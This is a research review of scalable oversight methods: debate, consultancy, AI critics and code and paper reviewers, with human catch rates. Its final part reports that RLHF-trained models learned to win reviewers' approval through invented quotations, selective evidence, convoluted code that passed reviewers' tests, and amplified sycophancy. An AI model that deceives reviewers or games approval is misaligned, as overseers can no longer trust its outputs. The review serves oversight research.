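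The longer version adds a comparison group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and another two scored 50% and 58%.

Ten people are too few to show that reviewers do better without the model's answer. But a person who researches the question alone can provide a more independent check. If the model is right 75% of the time, the person is right 73% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. In practice their errors would overlap, since some questions are hard for both. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the reviewer has relied on the model's answer.

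### Debate and consultancy

Recchia and colleagues' pilot included a simple version of AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If so, the debater with the right answer has an advantage, and training models to win debates would encourage them to tell the truth.

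Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is right half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using human advisers, mostly from New York University's debate team. Judges answered questions from QuALITY about a story that only the advisers could read. The advisers could show the judge short excerpts, which the system marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, even though the debates were about a third shorter.

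When the researchers replaced the human advisers with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for debate to help.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. Human judges who hadn't read the story scored 60% on their own, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate, close to the 89% that earlier research reported for people who could read the text.

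In these experiments the judge lacked information that the advisers had. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease, with GPT-4o as the adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61% to 60%).

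In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). The study had 507 participants across five formats. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

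| Experiment | Advisers | Consultancy: before and after | Debate: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50%, 74% | about 50%, 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60%, 78% | 60%, 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61%, 60% | 63%, 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51%, 49% | 41%, 58% |

The gain of 16 points in the last row is statistically significant but probably overstates the effect. Those participants happened to start well below chance, so guessing again would have brought them back towards 50%. After the debate they scored only eight points above chance. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject experts verified them, so some answers scored as wrong might have been defensible.

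Combining participants' answers helped, with accuracy rising from 46% before the debate to 65% after it when Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence. Letting participants discuss the debate brought no further improvement. Participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same analysis. After a consultancy, however, participants became more confident but not more accurate.

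### How a wrong consultant persuades people

Rahman and colleagues also report how people did when the consultant was right and when it was wrong, which shows what they caught.

| Consultant's position | Reviewer's view beforehand | Sessions | Reviewer right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Same as the consultant's | 90 | 19% |
| Wrong | Opposite | 140 | 49% |
| Right | Same as the consultant's | 135 | 90% |
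| Right | Opposite | 83 | 75% |

Reviewers rejected the consultant's position in 37% of the sessions where it was wrong (the first two rows combined) and 16% of the sessions where it was right (the other two rows). These rates are very close to the 38% and 18% in Recchia and colleagues' pilot, although the subjects, models and participants were different.

Before hearing a consultant argue for the wrong answer, 61% of these reviewers had been right. About half of those then changed their minds, so listening to the argument made the reviewers considerably less accurate. True arguments persuaded more people, 75% of those who had started out wrong, which is why the reviewers still did somewhat better than chance.

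When a wrong consultant agreed with what the reviewer already believed, the reviewer caught the error only 19% of the time (first row). This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch errors. It fits confirmation bias, but it may also have happened because these reviewers started with a wrong belief and the consultant gave them no reason to doubt it.

Debate helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from changing their minds. Among reviewers who started with strong confidence in the right answer, 13% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Among those with low confidence, the figures were 12% and 41%. Debate was not clearly better than consultancy at correcting people who started out wrong. Reviewers who were strongly confident in a wrong answer changed their minds in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference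 that could be due to chance.

### Which errors an opposing argument exposes

An opponent is especially useful against omissions. A consultant can mislead a judge without saying anything false, by quoting the passages that support an answer and leaving out the rest. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 52% of the judges' mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant withheld relevant evidence. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask for, but an opponent who has read it can quote the missing passage, so that a layperson can see that it contradicts the other side's argument.

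In a debate, catching an error depends on the opponent finding the evidence against it. In 46% of the mistakes judges made after debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or quotation. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the other debater had no chance to answer the argument that persuaded them.

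Verified quotations also make the judge's task easier. In the QuALITY experiments, the system marked verified excerpts, so judges could trust the words and only had to decide what they meant. Many expert disputes lack verified evidence like this. If two models disagree about whether an operation is safe, a layperson may understand both arguments and still not know which medical claim is true. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to revise an existing belief. Their judges' modest final accuracy is consistent with this, as are the larger gains in the experiments with hidden stories. But access to information isn't always enough. They also cite earlier experiments in which short debates didn't help people answer QuALITY questions.

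In the invented drug study, an opposing model could point out that the statistical test was wrong, which a layperson could then look up, or that the report left out a safety measure. But an opponent that saw only the report couldn't prove that the second run never happened. The judge would need the server's job record, or a debater who could show it to them.

Debate can also miss errors that both debaters share. If two copies of one model have the same false belief, neither will challenge it. The experiments always include the right answer among the two options, but in ordinary use both answers may be wrong, and a judge who picks the better one would still be approving an error.

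### Why a consultant that is wrong half the time is easy to beat

Someone who accepts everything a consultant says scores 50% if the consultant is wrong half the time. Most people use models that are right much more often, so accepting a model's answers works much better. A method can therefore beat consultancy in an experiment without beating what users already do.

The figures from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Let p be the share of the consultant's positions that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. A reviewer's accuracy is then:

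pc + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The table applies this with c at 37% and f at 16%, assuming neither rate changes as the consultant improves. It keeps debate accuracy at 70% because the judge hears both sides and doesn't know which one the model would have chosen.

| Share of the model's answers that are wrong | Accepting every answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 25% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
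| 10% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate has the highest accuracy in the first row and the lowest in the other two, although the judges are equally good in every row. Real reviewers would probably trust a better model more, so they would catch fewer errors and raise fewer false alarms.

Debate can still be useful for finding errors despite its low score. If judges do equally well whichever side the model prefers, they reject 70% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. That is a gap of 40 points, compared with 21 for consultancy. Debate makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also reject many more right answers. That might be worthwhile if a missed error is dangerous and somebody else can recheck whatever the judge rejects.

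When the consultant is wrong half the time (p = ½), accuracy equals ½ + (c − f)/2, so it directly measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and nobody can raise it just by trusting the model. Michael and colleagues chose this design as a harsh test, to represent a model that argues for falsehoods because people reward whatever sounds convincing. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants lowered the accuracy of language-model judges, while more persuasive debaters raised it.

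The design leaves out the reviewer's justified trust in a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any such method had beaten open consultancy. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because it also assigned the consultant's position.

Debate judges also don't know which answer the model prefers, whereas someone checking a report has usually read its conclusion already. The pilot by Recchia and colleagues comes closest to this situation, because participants who read arguments for both options could also ask the model which one it favoured. Reading both arguments made them less inclined to follow the model, and they did better on the questions it had got wrong. However, the researchers hadn't planned the comparison on those questions, and overall these participants did no better than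 if they had accepted every answer.

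## Critique studies: reviewers helped by a model that lists faults

A critic is a simpler aid than a debate. It lists the faults in an output, and the reviewer decides which are real. This should help with any error that is easier to confirm than to find. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so a reader who had missed the clue could confirm the critique in seconds.

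A critique is easy to confirm when anyone can read the evidence for it. But if the model objects that a proof step holds only for finite sets, or that a drug dose is too high for someone with kidney disease, a reviewer who doesn't know the subject has to look up the claim or trust the model.

### More flaws found in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a story or article. They asked paid labellers to list as many faults as they could in each summary. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

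The labellers with help found about 50% more faults, though many of the extra faults were minor. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those working alone, and needed only slightly more time. In a stricter test, other labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help, so even with help they missed more than half.

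Most of the model's critiques pointed out omissions from the summary. The critic could compare the summary with the full text, which makes omissions much easier to find than when nobody knows what a complete version would include.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people find this kind of summary easy to evaluate and that the models were no more capable than the labellers. The critic therefore mostly made competent readers more thorough, and the experiment is little evidence about reviewers who lack knowledge.

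### Faults a model recognises but doesn't state

A critic model can help a reviewer only with the faults it states. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could recognise more faults than they stated. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of the chance that each answer was flawed. The second used a written critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the fault was.

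For summaries, choosing answers by the model's private estimates gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The estimates also did better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition problems and reading-comprehension questions.

OpenAI interprets the gap as a sign that models detect problems they can't or don't describe. Saunders and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation. A model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor, and predict a flaw without having found a specific one to describe.

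Without a specific fault to check, a reviewer can't confirm a warning that an answer is probably flawed. The warning could still help them decide which answers to check first or send to an expert.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critics on harder material, computer programs written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs. Each contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. This requirement wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

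McAleese and colleagues used these programs to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, through RLHF. The contractors rated several critiques of each program. They had a description of the planted bug, so they could easily see whether a critique had caught it. Without a description, they agreed less often about which critique was better.

Other contractors from the same pool reviewed the programs without a model's help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, both caught many more of the planted bugs than these contractors did. On programs with natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

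McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why the contractors did worse. In order of importance, the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, they sometimes lacked domain knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the bugs were hard to find. A critic can fix the first problem by giving people more places to look. Weaker reviewers have the second problem, but it also affected people with years of programming experience. If a critic explains what a library function does, a reviewer who doesn't know the function can check the explanation in the manual.

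However, the critics also invented bugs. Their critiques contained many more imaginary problems and trivial complaints than the human ones did, although CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more inventions. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques per program and chose the one with the highest value of

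predicted quality + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, so it raises the catch rate at the cost of more false claims.

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. These mixed teams caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented bugs, though still more invented bugs than people working without a critic. The contractors could evidently recognise some of the bugs CriticGPT had invented.

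CriticGPT also found problems in answers, most of them not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Contractors who read its objections to these answers judged that they revealed a serious problem in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave ratings that indicated a serious problem to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. Some of the difference probably arises because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some may also come from contractors believing false objections.

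### What newer critics catch

Since then, several studies have measured what critics find on their own, which limits how much they can help. Of the 100 errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93, missing only the seven omissions mentioned earlier. For one of these, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the favourable ones.

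The systems clearly tended to miss some of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, all eleven systems, at these catch rates, would have missed the same error in fewer than one case in a thousand, rather than seven in a hundred. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying deleted text even when they had both the original and the edited version. The critiques of summaries show that models can find some omissions, but there may be others that a critic doesn't mention.

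The best system in Litvak's benchmark caught those 71 errors by writing 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had faults of their own. Litvak didn't measure how many were false, so we can't tell how much work it would take to sort them.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both the errors AI systems caught and their false flags. The researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, ranging from subtle ones, such as a changed second decimal, to blatant ones, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. They tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which combines several models with tools that check equations, rerun calculations and retrieve cited papers. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5, the best single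 model, given detailed instructions.

| Type of planted error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 18% | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% | 74% | 78% |
| Other, such as contradictions | 73% | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 81% | 71% | 77% |

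In astrophysics, the systems caught fewer errors in citations than in any other category. Skepthical did better on citations because it always retrieves the cited paper. The coding agent Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, the models seem to have learned enough of the literature to detect many misreported citations without looking them up.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on papers with no planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. This percentage is a share of all flags, not the false alarm rate used elsewhere in this report. But among the leading systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues such as contradictions. This is a problem for weaker reviewers because they are the least able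 to judge a claim about an equation. AI judges and automated tools did most of the scoring, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The share of errors caught also depends on which model is the critic. Given the same one-sentence prompt on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 12%. A reviewer who sees only one critic's short list of faults can't tell whether the paper has few errors or the critic missed many of them.

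### Errors that look normal to the critic

Critic models have trouble with some of the same errors that people do. Zietsman (2026) planted a textbook bug in each of five short programs, such as a function that got leap years wrong, and had Claude review each program five times. Claude caught every bug every time. It was less reliable with another five programs, which each broke a convention of a particular field. It always caught the three bugs that the code contained clues to, but it never noticed that one program estimated interest rates with a method that bond markets don't use.

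Zietsman then tested four AI reviewers on rules from other fields. One program had swapped the fuel reserves that international aviation rules require, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30 instead of the reverse. Only Gemini caught this, and it did so in all five runs. Claude stated in every run that the swapped values were the official ones. A layperson reading that review would probably have become more confident in the program. All four reviewers missed a hospital coding rule that certain codes for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis.

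These experiments are too small to give reliable catch rates. In the first version of one, comments in the code accidentally gave the correct conventions, so Claude only had to notice that the code didn't match the comments. Zietsman had to remove them to test what the model knew. Writing down the rule an output must follow can make an expertise error much easier to find, for a model critic and probably for a person too.

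Newer models still accept a lot of faulty code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a tool for building websites. All the changes had passed a standard set of tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The largest model, Opus, caught 33% of these at its low effort setting and 55% at high effort. Across all models and settings, the models raised false alarms in 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes (about 9%).

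These errors were harder to catch than average because the standard tests had already removed the easier ones. For 32 of the 55 changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so they may not have been errors, and accepting them could have been reasonable.

### Critics compared with experts

A human expert might still be better than a critic that makes these mistakes. To compare the two, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*FindTheFlaws*, 2026) collected solutions to hard problems and had experts mark the errors. They asked models whether each solution, or each sentence in it, was correct, and what was wrong with the flawed ones. For several subjects, they gave other experts the same tasks.

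The table gives two scores. The F1 score combines the share of correct material that the judge accepted with the share of accepted material that was correct, and a perfect score is 1. The other score is the share of errors for which the judge's explanation matched an expert's.

| Material | F1 score: best model, expert | Errors explained: best model, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical exam questions | 0.94, 0.55 | 80%, 34% |
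| Law | 0.90, 0.91 | 82%, 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94, 0.94 | 82%, 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90, 0.92 | 87%, 87% |
| Python programs | 0.98, 0.98 | not measured |

The experts were still slightly ahead in several areas, but all of these leads were small enough to be due to chance. Their clearest advantage was in Lojban, where they beat every model except OpenAI's o3. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the experts may not have that advantage over newer ones. The low medical scores come from a single clinician, and a panel might have done better.

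A model can recognise that a solution is wrong without giving a useful critique. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. A reviewer given the wrong reason may check it, find that it doesn't hold, and approve the flawed answer.

### Why OpenAI's code reviewer makes fewer comments

Critics are now part of everyday software development. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to review code for its own engineers and outside users. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside users. It can read the whole project and run the code, whereas earlier systems mostly saw only the changed lines. In tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms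 when it had this access.

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall (the share of real problems found) for higher precision (the share of comments that are right). Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, and then it catches nothing. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

Here p is the chance that the comment is right, S is the cost saved by fixing a real problem, V is the cost of checking the comment, and F is the harm from a false alarm. Rearranging this shows that a comment is worth making only if

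p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a developer would lose 60 minutes later if a real problem were missed, and a false alarm wastes 5 minutes on top of the time spent checking it. If an expert can check a comment in 10 minutes, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 23% chance of being right (15/65). For a less expert developer who needs 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 69% (45/65). Less expert reviewers therefore need a more precise critic, which will usually miss more errors. If the problem could cause a disaster, the potential loss is much larger, and even a warning that is unlikely to be right may be worth checking.

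Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms when OpenAI uses automated checks to train code-writing models, because these checks don't take up a developer's time and the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible.

Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments, and the figure was 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. These figures show that developers find many comments useful, but they don't measure precision, because a developer can follow a wrong comment or ignore a right one. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known problems in Codex's code than in human code. The reviewer and Codex are versions of the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, but the difference could also come from the kinds of problems in each set.

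### Telling a true critique from a false one

The case for critics assumes that reviewers can tell true critiques from false ones. Let r be the share of errors that the critic names, a the share of true critiques that the reviewer accepts, and m the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer finds alone. Then:

catch rate = ra + (1 − r)m

Suppose the critic names 70% of errors and the reviewer finds 20% of the errors it misses. The critic also wrongly criticizes half of all correct outputs, and the reviewer raises no other false alarms. A reviewer who accepts 90% of true critiques and 10% of false ones catches 69% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. A reviewer who accepts half of all critiques, true or false, catches 41% of errors and wrongly flags 25% of correct outputs. If the second reviewer could catch 30% of errors alone with no false alarms, the critic would make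 them worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

In a study by Saunders and colleagues, the people who wrote the deliberately misleading summaries judged whether the reviewers' critiques were valid. The share judged valid was about the same with a critic model's help (71%) as without it (73%). Reviewers with help wrote more critiques, however, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. These figures don't show how many of the model's false suggestions the reviewers rejected. The reviewers could also read the original text, whereas people checking expert work often can't understand the source material.

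In a more direct test in *FindTheFlaws*, programmers read a Python program and an argument that it was correct or incorrect, then judged whether the argument reached the right verdict. Their F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the best model. When the argument's verdict was wrong, their explanation of the mistake matched the reference explanation 60% of the time.

The expert programmers did much worse with arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, correctly explaining the flaw in only 26% of them, compared with 40% for the best model. Experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so ambiguity may be part of the problem. Still, a reviewer who accepts such a critique will correctly reject a faulty program but may send the developer to fix the wrong part. A layperson would probably find these flaws harder to identify than the experts did.

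Judging critiques of scientific papers also takes expertise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 critiques of papers in their own fields, or nearly ten minutes per critique. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's critiques correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect critiques than that human did.

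Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect critiques arose because the AI misunderstood a subfield's methods, lost track of information in a long document, or exaggerated a minor problem. A less expert human reviewer could catch some of the critiques that lost track of information, for instance by finding the supposedly missing details in an appendix, but would have much more trouble recognising that a critique misunderstands how a particular field works.

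### Critiques of critiques

One possible solution is to have AI models criticise the critiques too. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each extra layer of critique makes the human's job easier. At the first level, a person compared two answers and their reasoning, then chose an answer. At the second, they also saw two critiques of those answers, and at the third, two critiques of those critiques.

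When people wrote all the answers and critiques, accuracy on school mathematics questions rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of critique. Part of this gain comes from combining several people's work. A majority vote among people answering alone scored 82%, compared with 91% for the second level, which took the same total effort. But on civil service exam questions, the vote did almost as well as the critiques (84% compared with 86%).

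The benefit was smaller when people judged AI work on questions that were too hard for most of them. On difficult mathematics questions, participants scored 44% alone, and the larger of two AI models scored 63%. Participants scored 69% after comparing the model's answers, 70% with its critiques, and 66% at the third level. The test had few questions, so these last differences could easily be due to chance, but the results give little reason to expect that adding more levels will keep helping.

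People scored higher than the model, so they must have corrected some of its errors. But the experiment measured whether they chose the right final answer, not whether they recognised a false critique. Someone could score well by choosing whichever answer most of the critiques supported.

### When the reviewer stops looking

Reviewers who use a critic may also search less for errors it didn't mention. In a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started with a ChatGPT review found no more planted problems than those who reviewed the code unaided. ChatGPT had missed more than half of the problems on average. Similarly, when readers in the earlier breast-screening experiment could see the AI's prompts, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams using OpenAI's code reviewer could start treating a review with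 no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

Reviewers who use the same critic may also stop judging independently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a study in which four people rated a machine-learning paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish an effect, and they might have agreed because the critique was good. But if the critique left out a serious fault, all four could have missed it.

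Using different critics helps only partly. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their critiques, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. But about a quarter of the AI reviewers' critiques raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. People can keep the variety of human reviews and still benefit from the critic's additional findings by writing down their own findings before they read the critic's.

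## Models trained to win reviewers' approval

A catch rate measures how well particular reviewers catch a particular model's errors. If developers then train the model on those reviewers' verdicts, the mix of errors changes, because training discourages only the errors that reviewers notice. The reviewers can be as careful as before and still catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

### How approval changes the mix of errors

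Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Half of the wrong answers contain an easy error, which reviewers catch 80% of the time, and half contain a hard error, which they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers approve 90% of the right answers. In a very simple form of training, developers keep only the approved answers, and the model learns to give each kind of answer as often as it appears among them.

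| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all answers | 50% | 36% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 32% | 24% |
| Wrong answers that reviewers approve, as a share of all answers | 25% | 24% | 23% |

The model improves, but nearly all of the improvement comes from making fewer of the errors that reviewers would have caught anyway. The share of answers that are wrong but approved barely falls. If a type of error starts with a share w and reviewers approve it with probability a, its share after n rounds is proportional to waⁿ. The mix of errors therefore shifts towards those that reviewers approve most often, and the catch rate here falls towards 20%.

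A similar effect can occur with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the untrained model's high-scoring answers than among all its answers. The hard errors in the example meet the same condition. They make up 25% of all answers but 29% of the approved ones, so the first round makes them more common even though the total number of errors falls.

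Reinforcement learning can go further than this kind of filtering. It gradually adjusts the model towards whatever scores well, so the model can end up making convincing errors that it rarely made before.

### Reviewers' verdicts before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to measure the effect on human reviewers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from QuALITY, the reading benchmark used in the sandwiching experiments, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote Python programs to solve puzzles from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per puzzle.

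Asking people to rate every output during training would cost too much, so developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the main model to get high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the passages. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that programmers checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The test-based reward had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two reviewers' verdicts.

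The reviewers were competent but short of time. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. The 10 programmers, students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. After a training phase, Wen and colleagues had dropped another ten people from each group, including readers who agreed blindly with the model and careless programmers. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

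| Task and reward | Change in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

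Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but reviewers approved more of their work. The share of errors that reviewers caught fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward model, from 53% to 30% with the second, and from 70% to 52% for programs. These figures overstate how much reviewers caught, because "unsure" answers counted as rejections. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers' judgments were less accurate than chance.

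Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the drop. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the setup, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible reviewers can't explain it either. Reviewers also put at least as much effort into checking those outputs as the original model's. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

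Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness instead of predicted approval. Accuracy rose, and the false approval rate increased much less than it had with the other rewards. So the drop in catch rates depended on what the training rewarded, not just on further training.

### Which errors survived

On the passages, the untrained model's errors were often easy to spot. In one case it defended answer A at the start and answer B at the end, a surface error that anyone who read to the end could see. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers, and its reasoning errors were subtler, such as a false claim about what caused an event.

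Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more persuasive. One question asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The untrained model gave a vague argument about publishers' income. The trained model presented what looked like a long quotation, with named researchers and estimates of benefits to the British, American and Australian economies. The reviewer agreed, citing the estimates. In other cases the trained model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. A reviewer can catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but a selective quotation will be there, so the reviewer has to find what the model left out.

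The trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first one. Training had used only two tests per puzzle, neither written by the reviewers, so the model had learned to handle the kind of case people tend to try. On a puzzle about winter tyres that wear out after a fixed number of days, the trained model's program passed three of the reviewer's tests, including one that the untrained model's program had failed. It passed only 44.7% of the full test set.

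The trained model's programs were also harder to read. For another puzzle, the untrained model put its faulty logic in a short, separate function, where reviewers could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote one tangle of nested loops and conditions, so reviewers resorted to testing the program. It passed every test they wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. Reviewers also tended to look first for common slips, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these.

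Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect faulty outputs. It was almost perfect at detecting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. A detector's success on deliberately created misbehaviour, like a catch rate on planted errors, may not carry over to errors that arise in training.

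### The stories that the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems with the training on passages. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check whether the story supported it.

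The model in training saw at most the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model mostly can't learn to answer correctly, so the main way it can score higher is by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

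The programming experiment had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that reviewers found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain most of the effect on programs.

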